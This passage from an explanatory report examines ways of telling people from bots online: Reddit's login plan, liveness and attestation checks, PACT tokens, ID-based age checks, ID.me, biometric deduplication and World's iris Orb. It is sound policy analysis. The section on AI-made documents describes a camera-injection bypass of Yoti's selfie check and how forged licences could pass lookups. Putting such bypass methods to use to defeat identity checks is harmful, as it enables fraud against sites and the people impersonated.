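Another reply is that reading stays free. On a site that most people visit for information, they lose little by not posting. But free reading does little for people shut out of a petition or consultation, where the point is to be counted.

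### Reddit's plan to require a login

Reddit is planning the opposite, with free posting but an account required for most reading. In October 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would become "primarily logged-in". *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million average daily visitors in the previous quarter, or 59%, were logged out.

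The plan would not turn all of them away, because Huffman wants to keep open the front page and posts that people reach through a shared link or a search. Many logged-out visitors could also create an account or already have one. Reddit plans to try different limits in selected markets outside the United States first, so how many visitors it will lose is still unknown.

Huffman's main argument concerns scraping, the bulk copying of posts by programs. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) relays a report from The Verge that he said the "vast majority" of unauthorised access happens through logged-out pages. An account lets Reddit limit how much each visitor downloads and ban those who take too much. A scraper can still open many accounts, but it has to keep replacing the banned ones.

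Reddit also has commercial reasons to require logins. Logged-in users see better-targeted ads, and Reddit sells access to its data to companies such as OpenAI and Google. *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit's quarterly revenue had risen 53% to $895 million, but visits from search engines had fallen significantly. Scraping is still a real problem, but if a login requirement also increases ad revenue, Reddit may keep it after that problem is solved.

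An account ties together everything a person reads while logged in, even on Reddit, which Huffman says doesn't want to know who its users are. Someone looking for advice about an abortion, a debt or an abusive parent may not want that history to exist, even under a made-up name.

### Checks on accounts that look automated

A site can challenge only the accounts it suspects. Reddit announced such checks in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that an account showing signs of automation may have to use Face ID (Apple's face recognition) or a passkey (a login key that a person unlocks on their own device). Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit does not check whether AI wrote an account's posts.

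A passkey shows that someone probably performed a physical action, but one person can do this for many accounts (PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land also reports that Reddit already removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day.

In October 2026, X introduced a similar check for accounts flagged for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to its notice, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Their owners must send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. X will soon let people wave a hand at the camera instead. Hutchinson suggests in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) that this could be less intrusive.

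Testing only users whose activity looks unusual can spare most people the check. If 5% of people can't complete a check, a site that tests everyone refuses that 5%. If the site wrongly flags only 2% of people, and 5% of those fail, it refuses 0.1%. But people whose activity looks unusual may also have more trouble with the check. If the site flags 10% of a group that uses assistive software, and 30% of those flagged can't complete the check, the site refuses 3% of the group, or 30 times the rate for everyone else.

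Platforms sometimes flag legitimate accounts by mistake. In March 2026, a bug in a new X spam filter wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours. Users complained of vague suspension notices and instant rejections of their appeals, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, later said the company had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some long-standing users could not post because X had flagged their activity as possibly automated. Complaints like these don't show how common the mistakes are.

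PPC Land also reports that one worried Reddit user had lost an Instagram account after a false flag, and that sending videos of themselves had not restored it. Others feared that hostile users could trigger checks on anyone with an unpopular opinion, because Reddit uses people's reports and comments to spot bots.

### Device attestation

Device attestation relies on the manufacturer to vouch for the phone or computer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a protected part of the hardware. When a site or app requests it, the device signs a statement about the software it is running, and the site or app checks the signature. This makes a phone harder to fake than a browser profile, because an attacker can't copy the key by copying files.

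Apple has used this method since 2022 in its Private Access Tokens. Apple checks the device, and a separate issuer supplies a limited number of single-use tokens, which the device can show to websites in place of a CAPTCHA. This helps people who struggle with the puzzles. Sites can't use the tokens to link a person's visits as long as Apple and the issuer don't pool their information. Mozilla accepts that the tokens protect privacy and have shown that rate limits work.

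Mozilla objects that the tokens require a device that its manufacturer still controls. If many sites required them, people would have to buy expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web. Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, which it abandoned in 2023, would also have attested to the browser. Sites could then have accepted only browsers on an approved list, making it nearly impossible to launch a new one. Mozilla has a stake in this, since it makes a browser but not the phones and operating systems that would provide the attestation. Its objection is still sound, because owning an approved device is not a reliable test of whether a user is a person.

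Strict attestation would affect several groups:

- **Old devices.** Some lack the protected hardware, and a site could also reject a phone that no longer gets updates.
- **Shared devices.** A library computer has one allowance for everyone who uses it, so one heavy user could exhaust it for the rest.
- **Modified devices and apps.** A person may have changed the software to block ads, make text readable or keep an old phone working.
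- **Open-source systems.** If volunteers built the operating system, the manufacturer may refuse to vouch for it.

In late 2025, X's attestation check began to lock out people who used modified versions of its app, such as NeoFreeBird. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that they could at first get back in by resetting their password in a browser, but that X then blocked this too. These users could presumably switch to the official app, but someone whose phone fails the check has to buy another phone.

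A bot operator can spread the cost of a phone much more easily than an ordinary user can. If an acceptable used phone costs $100 and lasts two years, an operator who runs it every day pays about 14 cents a day and can use it on hundreds of sites. A person without one has to pay the full $100 before posting at all. Sellers of high-quality account verifications already run large banks of phones, so attestation would raise their costs without shutting them out.

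### PACT

In June 2026 Mozilla described Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a design meant to keep the privacy of Apple's tokens without depending on approved hardware. Under the design, many kinds of organisation, not just device makers, could vouch for a visitor. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are also working on PACT.

Suppose a woman pays for a VPN and wants to join a forum:

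1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor". It gives her browser a small batch of tokens called Endorsements, which show that she has something scarce, in this case a subscription.
2. The forum has a "Moderator", usually the forum itself, with a list of Anchors it trusts. Her browser spends an Endorsement and proves that it came from one of them without revealing which. The Moderator gives her a Credential that contains a hidden balance.
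3. When she uses the forum, her browser proves that the balance is high enough. The Moderator can raise or lower it according to her behaviour, but can't see the exact balance or link the visit to her earlier ones.

The forum learns only whether she is within its limit. PACT doesn't prove that she is a person, and it isn't meant to keep AI out. An AI agent could carry her Credential, or the company running the agent could act as its Anchor. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* similarly describes the aim as separating authorised agents from abusive bots.

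PACT would be fairer than strict attestation because a person with an old or modified phone could use a subscription or a long-standing account instead. Someone with no suitable Endorsement would get a CAPTCHA or a login form, as they do now. However, sites may put less effort into this fallback once most visitors no longer need it. They may also make it stricter, since bots will make up a larger share of its users.

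Because the Moderator can't tell which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has to give all newcomers the same starting balance, and the weakest Anchor limits how high that balance can be. Mozilla lists phone numbers as "naturally scarce", but the Cambridge prices suggest that a verified number can cost an attacker 10 cents. A Moderator that accepts phone numbers would have to keep the starting balance low. If it stops accepting them, people who have a phone but no subscriptions or established accounts would have no way in.

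A third-party Moderator can cover many sites, so good behaviour on one improves a person's access to all of them, and a penalty reduces it. Mozilla acknowledges that this could concentrate power, though each site would choose its own Moderator. Mistakes could also be hard to correct, because a Moderator that can't link a person's visits may not be able to find out why their balance fell. Someone with several Anchors could use another Endorsement to get a new Credential, but someone with only one Anchor might have to wait for more Endorsements or go back to the CAPTCHA.

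## Identity documents and age checks

A government identity document is much harder to get in bulk than a phone number, and most adults in rich countries already have one. Comparing the document with its holder's face can also show that a comment came from the person named on the document, which the FCC could not check in its net neutrality docket. But document checks exclude people without suitable papers, as well as many who have them but won't show them to a website. When researchers asked adults to photograph their ID for an age check, only about a quarter did.

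### How a remote document check works

Websites usually hire a specialist company to check documents. Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Papers, Please*, studied the software of one such company, Yoti, which checks ages for many adult websites. A check with an identity document goes roughly like this:

1. The visitor photographs the document and the browser uploads the pictures. People fail here if they have no document, or only a type that the check doesn't support. Someone with an old camera or shaking hands may not get a clear picture, and a blind person may not know whether the card is in the frame.
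2. Yoti's server reads the text. For an American driving licence, Yoti also sends details such as the name, gender, birth date and document number to an association of state motor vehicle agencies, or to a data broker in states that don't allow this. A person whose records disagree, perhaps because of a clerk's typing error, could fail through no fault of their own.
3. If the website wants it, the visitor takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. People who have aged, been ill or changed their appearance are more likely to fail, and face matching is less accurate for some groups than others.
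4. Yoti tells the website the visitor's age, or only whether they passed. A website can also ask for staff to review checks, in which case Yoti may process the data for up to 28 days and may send it to India.
5. Yoti says it deletes the data from most kinds of age check as soon as the check ends. But it stores photos from an unfinished document check for 25 hours, so a person who gives up halfway still leaves a copy of their ID behind. It keeps a record of the result for up to six months.

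When a check fails by mistake, the website loses one visitor among many, but that visitor may have no other document to try.

To stop a Sybil attack, the site or its contractor would also have to keep a record of each document, or at least a scrambled version of its number, so that nobody could use the document for a second account. A leak could then expose more data.

### People without usable papers

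More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The number has fallen from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of these people are children whose births were never registered, so a document check would exclude at most about 400 million adults for lacking proof of identity.

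Over 85% of people without ID live in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa has 412 million of them, more than half the total. In nine countries, eight of them in that region, the gap in ID ownership between men and women exceeds five percentage points, and in Niger it is more than 20. Among women without ID in countries with large gaps, 47% said they would have to travel too far to apply, 42% lacked the necessary documents and 35% said it cost too much. The 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* found that adults in low-income countries were less likely to have ID if they were poor, rural or under 25, or had little schooling.

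Some gates might instead ask for an online digital ID, a government-recognised credential for proving identity remotely. By the World Bank's latest count, more than 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, lack access to one (Eichholtzer, *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, 2026). About 1.49 billion of the 2.8 billion live in lower-middle-income countries (Women's World Banking, *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap*, 2026).

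Even these figures understate the problem, because "access" here means only that a country offers such an ID. In the surveyed countries that offer an online digital ID, the World Bank found that about 32% of adults owned one and 23% had used it. Ownership was higher among men by 11 percentage points in Turkey and 9 in Indonesia and Ukraine, but higher among women by 8 in Mongolia.

Offering a phone check instead will not help many of these people. Women's World Banking counts 155 countries that require ID to register a mobile number, and the World Bank reports that about 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card.

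People in rich countries can also lack usable papers. Refugees may have fled without documents, or hold a passport they can't safely ask their old government to renew. At least 94 countries let non-nationals register in their main identity system, according to the World Bank, but the card they receive only helps them online if a website's contractor accepts it.

Homeless people often lose documents to theft or bad weather. Getting a replacement can require a fee, a postal address and another document, which they may have lost at the same time. The World Bank knew of only 15 countries that replace IDs free of charge in all circumstances.

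A trans person's document may show an old name, an old photo or a gender that no longer fits. Updating a licence may not solve this, because Yoti sends details including name and gender to outside databases, which may still have the old ones. Even a successful check can reveal to a company that someone is trans. It is unclear how often such mismatches cause refusals online.

### How adults respond to age checks

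Age checks are the largest existing test of requiring identity documents for online access. Twenty-five US states require age checks for websites with a substantial amount of sexual material, and the laws in 16 of those states specifically mention government ID, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Most age-check laws restrict reading and viewing, but others now cover sites where people post. According to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes such laws, Australia has barred under-16s from social media since late 2025, and Britain's Online Safety Act came into force the same year.

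Checking teenagers' ages poses a further problem because many are old enough to join but too young to have ID. In Germany, for example, only people over 16 must have an identity document, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026).

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, tested what adults do when faced with an age check. They advertised on Reddit, Meta's platforms and an adult advertising network for a study of romantic film clips with adult content, and 1,635 people took part. Before seeing any clips, each person had to go through an age check by AgeGuardian, a company the researchers had made up. The researchers assigned the type of check at random and kept all photos on participants' own devices without telling them.

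| Age check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Email address, looked up in databases | 86% |
| Selfie, from which AI estimates age | 51% |
| Photo of government ID | 23% |
| Same, with a promise to use the data only for the age check | 24% |
| Same, with a further promise to delete identifying data | 27% |
| Photo of government ID and a liveness check | 18% |

Almost everyone ticked the box, so few people were leaving for unrelated reasons. The promises about data made no statistically significant difference. AgeGuardian did not assess anyone's document, so these losses are in addition to any caused by a real check's mistakes. Counting only the people a check rejects would miss them.

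The experiment probably exaggerates the losses for some other uses, because nobody had heard of AgeGuardian and people who gave up missed only a few film clips. Someone with a strong opinion on a new regulation might try harder. But even a much smaller loss would matter in a public consultation. If the people behind the four million apparently genuine net neutrality comments had dropped out at the experiment's rate, only about a million comments would have remained.

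Companies can also avoid the checks by leaving places that require them. Minocha and colleagues report that the social network Bluesky stopped offering its service in Mississippi because of the state's age-check law for social media. Adults there lost access regardless of what identity documents they had.

### Which sites use the checks, and where the data goes

To find out how widely websites use age checks, Minocha and colleagues loaded the home pages of a million popular sites in August 2025. They used servers in Texas and Georgia, which required checks, and New York, which did not. They searched the pages' code for signs of more than 60 verification companies. Among the 780,391 sites that loaded in all three states, they found signs of one on 1,650 sites in Georgia, 1,602 in Texas and 619 in New York.

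Yoti appeared on 991 of the Georgia sites, or 60%. Two customers probably account for more than 90% of these, since 701 seem to belong to Hammy Media, an operator of adult sites, and another 214 to Multi Media. So someone whom Yoti misjudges on one site could well face the same check on hundreds of others.

Many adult sites ignore the laws. Minocha and colleagues detected a check on only about 14% of sites that label themselves as adult. The true share is probably higher, because when the team examined 200 such sites by hand, it found checks on 48 (24%), a third of which its software had missed. Still, most adult sites seem to let everyone in. The team suspects that these sites gain visitors who don't want to show ID, though it did not measure traffic.

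Yoti's checks also shared information with companies other than Yoti and the website. The visitor's browser contacted outside companies that look up internet addresses, which could then learn that someone at the visitor's address was using Yoti. For the selfie check, Yoti collected details such as the device's memory, processor and connection type, which together could help identify the device. When a visitor used a credit card, the payment company Stripe learned which website they had come from. *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech team's online summary, says Yoti reports having fixed the Stripe problem, but the team has not confirmed this.

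State laws on keeping the data vary. Most require companies to delete personal information after a check, and South Dakota makes it a crime to keep or sell it. Virginia has no deletion rule. Tennessee requires companies to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" records and to check visitors again after 60 minutes. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of adult sites in Europe, reports that most providers have no audited guarantees about what they collect or how long they keep it, which makes it hard for visitors to know whether a company follows such rules.

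In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers had stolen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos. Discord blamed 5CA, its customer support contractor, and said the breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams (Fortune (2026)).

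People who have trouble with an age check are the most likely to contact support. If they have to send in an ID to correct a mistake, the people the check misjudged will also bear much of the risk of a leak. A site that promptly deletes documents from its main check can still accumulate them through appeals.

### Is an online check like showing ID in a shop?

US courts were once sceptical of online age checks. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against indecent material online, partly because websites had no effective way to tell adults from children.

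The Court took a different view in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025, upholding by 6 to 3 a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The lower court had used strict scrutiny, under which the government must choose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim.

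Yoti told the justices that an online check is equivalent to a bartender checking ID. There is a good argument for this view, since shops have long had to refuse to sell some things to children, and it would be odd if that duty disappeared online. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in the majority opinion, quoted by the ABA Journal, that "a website operator cannot look at its visitors and estimate their ages". Unlike a bartender, a website cannot turn away an obvious twelve-year-old without asking for anything.

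However, the same difference counts against the comparison, because a bartender can see the customer and most older people never have to show ID, whereas a website has to check everyone. The bartender also hands the card back, while Minocha and colleagues argue that an online check creates a record that is easy to copy, can last indefinitely and reaches companies the customer has never heard of. The majority called the burden on adults modest, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which three-quarters of adults did not complete a document check. Estimating age from a selfie is closer to the bartender's glance, but about half of the adults did not complete that check either.

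Legal commentators disagree about whether adults have a right to see this material without proving their age. National Review's *Court Upholds Texas Age-Verification Law for Porn Websites* praises the ruling for preserving both the rule that states may not ban adults from material that is obscene only for minors and states' power to keep minors away from it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the Court treated a burden on adults' access more leniently than a ban.

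*Paxton* offers little support for a law that would require ID to comment on politics. The ruling depends on the government's power to keep certain sexual material from children, and the government has no such power over ordinary political speech. Courts would probably apply a stricter test to such a law. A private forum can still ask for ID, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

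Age checks can also work without documents. According to Lawfare, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect in 2027, will have phones and computers ask for the main user's age bracket during setup and pass it on to apps. People don't have to upload anything, but the check relies on whoever sets up the device to tell the truth.

### Identity checks on unemployment claims

Document checks have delayed money that people needed for rent and food. During the pandemic, at least 25 US state agencies hired ID.me, a company that compares applicants' faces with their documents, to prevent identity theft in unemployment benefits and other programmes.

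*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that ID.me's automated check could not verify 10% to 15% of users, who then had to prove their identity on a video call. Some of these users may have been fraudsters, so this is not a false rejection rate. In April 2021, the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of 21 states and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. ID.me had stopped letting people book calls because appointments were "hindering efficiency".

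A four-hour queue is much harder for someone who shares a phone or uses a library computer. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021, and 23% had no desktop or laptop. In New Jersey, where applicants could also verify their identity in person through another company, the average wait was six minutes. That is only one state, and other differences may have shortened the wait, but it suggests that offering a second way to verify can reduce the queue for the first.

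Fraud checks can block many eligible people. California stopped payments on 1.1 million unemployment claims it had flagged as potentially fraudulent, without warning the workers. More than 600,000 of those claims, over half, were legitimate, and the workers missed weeks of payments before the state unfroze their accounts, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022), which advises the state legislature.

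The true share may be higher, because some eligible people probably never responded. In *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), the same office says that the state counted claims in its regular programme as fraud if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. This made the check look much more effective than it was, because some of these workers had already used up their benefits and others may have given up after failing to send in documents. The state suspected $1.3 billion of fraud in that programme, but the office says the real amount may have been as little as $100 million.

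ID.me defended its record in a statement to Biometric Update, saying it had raised pass rates at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, from 40% under an earlier automated system to over 70%, while reducing fraud. If so, its service was an improvement for many taxpayers, although close to 30% of attempts still failed.

### How much fraud document checks stop

GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a 2024 report by the US government's auditor, puts likely losses to unemployment fraud at between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. ID.me's chief executive had claimed losses of more than $400 billion, but the House investigation found no basis for that figure. The fraud rate was higher in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary federal programme for self-employed people and others, which at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. In California,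 94% of the suspected fraud was in federally funded programmes that lacked the regular programme's basic safeguards.

Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reports that some states received hundreds of unemployment applications a day that obviously came from bots, according to Michele Evermore, formerly of the Labor Department, and that officials asked whether they had to send the bots a decision that could be appealed. An agency that doesn't send one to suspected bots will sometimes deny a real person an appeal.

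Officials in several states told GAO that identity checks helped. In one state, they said extra checks helped end a surge in thieves taking over genuine claims. This is reasonable evidence that document checks can stop identity theft, but it comes from interviews and does not show how much fraud the checks prevented or how many eligible people they turned away.

GAO also found cases that the checks missed. One applicant passed an identity check and received over $13,000, although their paperwork suggested that they worked in another state. Another claim, with several signs of fraud, also cost over $13,000 because the applicant filed it a month before the state introduced identity checks, and the state did not apply them to existing claims. A forum that checks only new members would likewise leave its existing fake accounts in place.

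Some fraud was detectable without asking anyone for a document. In one sample of payments, GAO found an email address associated with over 2,000 others.

### Can the checks still stop AI-made documents?

There is little good public evidence on this, but the way the checks work suggests where they are weak. Minocha and colleagues wrote a browser extension that replaced the camera's picture with a stored selfie before it reached Yoti's servers. Yoti accepted the selfie, although the company says in its documentation that nobody can alter the image before it arrives. The method still worked on the version current in February 2026. The team used a real photo and tested the age estimate, not a full document check, but an attacker could try the same method with an AI-generated face or a fake licence.

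Looking up a licence in official records should expose a fake with an invented name and number, but it may not expose one that combines the forger's face with a real person's details, which forgers can get from leaks like Discord's. Yoti's list of what it sends for the lookup includes the name, birth date and document number but no photo, so the details would match the record and the forger's selfie would match the card. The check would then depend on spotting flaws in the picture of the card, which probably becomes harder as image generators improve.

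A stronger check reads the chip in a passport or identity card, which holds data signed by the issuing government. A forger can't produce that signature with an image generator. But the holder needs a document with a chip and a phone that can read it, and in its 2021 data the World Bank had identified only about 100 countries with chips in their identity cards.

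## Iris, fingerprint and face scans

Scanning people's irises, fingerprints or faces could limit each person to one account without requiring identity documents, which might help people whom document checks exclude. Iris scans seem accurate enough to do this among millions of people. Face scans are much less reliable for this, and their errors affect some groups more than others. The best measurements of what happens when a government makes such scans compulsory come from India, where the records attached to the scans caused much of the harm.

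### Matching one person and searching everyone

A phone that unlocks by face scan makes a one-to-one comparison. Software turns the new picture into a set of numbers, compares them with a stored set and calculates a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the phone unlocks. A selfie check against an identity document works the same way.

This cannot show whether someone already has an account under another name. To find out, the operator has to compare each newcomer with everyone enrolled, which is a one-to-many search.

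The two errors have opposite effects in the two systems. A false match on a phone lets an impostor in, but in a duplicate search it causes a newcomer to be refused because the software has mistaken them for someone already enrolled. A missed match locks an owner out of their phone, but in a duplicate search it lets someone enroll twice and get a second account.

False matches also become more likely as more people enrol. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the standard formula. Patrick Grother tests these systems at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. If *FMR* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* people have already enrolled, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is:

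1 − (1 − *FMR*)ᴺ

When the risk is small, it is roughly *N* × *FMR*, so ten times as many people means ten times the risk. The table applies the formula to two error rates.

| People already enrolled | *FMR* of 1 in 1 million | *FMR* of 1 in 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 200 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
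| 1 billion | almost 100% | 1 in 200 |

Apple claims the first rate for Face ID. That rate is excellent for unlocking a phone but too high to be useful for finding duplicates among a million people.

The second rate comes from *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, in which John Daugman compared 632,500 iris images from border checks in the United Arab Emirates with one another. At reasonable thresholds, fewer than 1 in 200 billion pairs of different eyes matched. The result is old, and Daugman invented the method he was testing, but the database was large and covered 152 nationalities.

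The total number of people wrongly refused grows even faster than the risk to each newcomer. At the iris rate, a system would wrongly refuse about 250 of the first 10 million people who tried to enrol, and about 2.5 million of the first billion.

An operator can raise the threshold to prevent this, but the search will then miss more duplicates. Grother notes that some newer search algorithms keep the risk roughly constant as the database grows, so the increase that the formula predicts does not occur in every product.

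### Whose faces the software confuses

Grother's figures for a 2023 Innovatrics algorithm show how much the false match rate can vary at a single threshold. Each comparison pairs two different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Group | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

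On a phone, these errors make it easier for someone else to get into an older Nigerian woman's account, but in a duplicate search they would keep her from opening one. Under the formula, she would have a 75% chance of a false match if 100 other women from her group had enrolled, compared with 0.6% for a young Polish man if 100 others from his group had enrolled.

A large search would need a stricter threshold than that, but false match rates can still differ widely between groups. In tests of one-to-many searches, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women with someone in the database, compared with about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men.

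Better cameras won't solve this, because false matches occur even in pristine photographs, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. It says one possible cause is that the images used to train the algorithm include too few people from a group. Grother points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so the gap depends partly on how developers build the software. He advises buyers to avoid algorithms whose error rates vary between groups.

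Missed matches depend much more on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at a bad angle. NIST sorts its results by region of birth, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

Age also affects accuracy. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers. It did best on people who had enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Identical twins, who make up about 0.7% of the US population, are hard for any face search to tell apart, so the first twin to join a site might well block the other from joining.

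### How the Orb works

World, formerly called Worldcoin, uses irises for its duplicate search. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and a company called Tools for Humanity builds most of it. Sign-up takes place at an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras inside:

1. **Photographs.** The Orb photographs the person's face and eyes. Because the company controls the camera, an attacker can't simply feed in a stored picture, as researchers did with Yoti's age check. But people have to travel to an Orb.
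2. **Iris code.** Software turns the texture of each iris into a long string of ones and zeros. Two pictures of the same eye give strings that mostly agree, while strings from different eyes disagree at about half their positions.
3. **Splitting.** According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the Orb then anonymises the code using a method called Anonymized Multi-Party Computation. The method divides the code into pieces that look random on their own, and different organisations hold them.
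4. **Duplicate check.** The organisations jointly compare the new code with every enrolled one, without putting any code back together. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports a top speed of 50 million comparisons per second.
5. **Credential.** If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID on their phone, which they can show to websites without giving a name.
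6. **Deletion.** Tools for Humanity says that the Orb then deletes all the data and that an encrypted copy stays on the person's phone. The pieces of the iris code remain with the outside organisations, because without them nobody could detect a second sign-up.

Splitting a code among organisations can hide it. For example, to split a 1 among three organisations, a computer could give random digits to the first two, say 0 and 1, and then give the third a 0 to make the number of ones odd. To split a 0, it would make the number even. All three organisations together can work out the original digit, but any two can't. World's method is more elaborate because it also has to calculate with the pieces.

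The protection therefore depends on the organisations not pooling what they hold. Crowdfund Insider lists the software company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the South Korean university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company's claim that both contracts and technology prevent the parties from sharing the data, and that World never has access to the images.

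The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* reports that until 2024, people could choose to let World store their images. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* argues that even without the images, a code unique to each person is sensitive. It cites Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who asked whether the code might reveal someone's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. Splitting the code is a serious answer to this criticism, but earlier users joined under weaker protection.

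### From dating profiles to Zoom calls

World says it had scanned more than 12 million people by spring 2025. In April 2026, it said people had used World ID more than 450 million times, though that total gives little indication of how many people use it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that the project has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up.

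Tinder users in Japan, the United States and some other markets can show a badge if they have visited an Orb. For a limited time, they also received five free "Boosts", which push a profile to the top of local results. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified people. These are small gates, since people without a World ID can still join Tinder but get less attention there.

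World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's business customers on October 18, 2026. It compares the face image from the Orb, a live selfie and the video that others on the call can see (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge. One check lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days.

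The Zoom check is a one-to-one face comparison, so it avoids the problems of searching a large database. It is also meant for a different threat, criminals who use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) to impersonate colleagues. World cites the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a call on which every other participant was fake. A company that has been defrauded this way has good reason to want more proof of identity than a familiar face on screen.

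World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. Its first partners include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Bain's cryptocurrency arm and Pantera have also bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World presented the Zoom product as part of a set of tools for banks. The tools combine liveness checks with cryptographic credentials, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026). Torpey notes that no bank had been named as a customer.

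Employees may find it hard to refuse a scan when the Orb is in their office and their boss can see the badge. Regulators had already raised a similar concern about people who were paid to sign up.

### Paying people to enrol

World attracted many of its first users with its own cryptocurrency, WLD. The Block reported in 2024 that many recipients of sign-up tokens lived in less-developed countries. In Kenya in 2023, crowds queued for tokens then worth about $50.

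World's payments drew poor people in first, unlike a poll tax, which kept them out by charging them. One argument for the payments is that a system meant for everyone has to reach people who would never pay for it. Someone who knows what they are agreeing to may also reasonably prefer $50 to keeping their iris private. But a person can't replace an iris after a leak, and people who need the money most will find the offer hardest to refuse. Torpey reports that WLD has fallen by around 95% from its peak, so people who kept their tokens may have received much less than they expected.

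Several authorities have objected to the payments or to the scanning itself:

| Authority | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection agency, March 2024 | Halted collection for up to three months | Complaints about poor information, scans of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, May 2024 | Ordered scanning to stop | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
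| Brazil's data protection authority, January 2025 | Banned payment for iris scans | Payment could interfere with free consent |
| Kenya's High Court, May 2025 | Ordered deletion of biometric data collected in the country | The project had obtained consent by offering WLD |
| The Philippines' National Privacy Commission, October 2025 | Ordered the company to cease and desist | Tokens were an "undue influence" that made consent invalid |

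Authorities in Portugal and Indonesia have acted against the project too. The Spanish order was temporary, but in December 2024 the data protection authority of Bavaria, which supervises the company for the European Union, ordered it to provide a deletion procedure that complies with EU law. Brazil's authority rejected the company's request to resume payments.

World appealed the Bavarian decision, arguing that its split codes are anonymous. EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but that right does not cover anonymous data. If World erased every trace of someone's iris, that person could enrol again and get a second World ID. Any system that limits each person to one account has this problem, because it must keep some record of people who have left.

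The company's other replies also focus on privacy. According to Torpey, product chief Tiago Sada told Fortune that users realise neither Altman nor the company needs to receive their pictures, and cited the project's open-source code in support. That addresses part of the objection about what happens to the data, but not the finding in Kenya and the Philippines that people had not freely agreed, which would hold even if the cryptography were perfect.

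### What India's Aadhaar shows

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, uses both kinds of matching. When someone enrols, it searches for duplicates using their fingerprints, irises and face, then gives them a 12-digit number. Afterwards, a shop or office can check one fingerprint against the record for that number. More than a billion people have enrolled in Aadhaar, far more than in World. Researchers have studied what happened when states made people use it.

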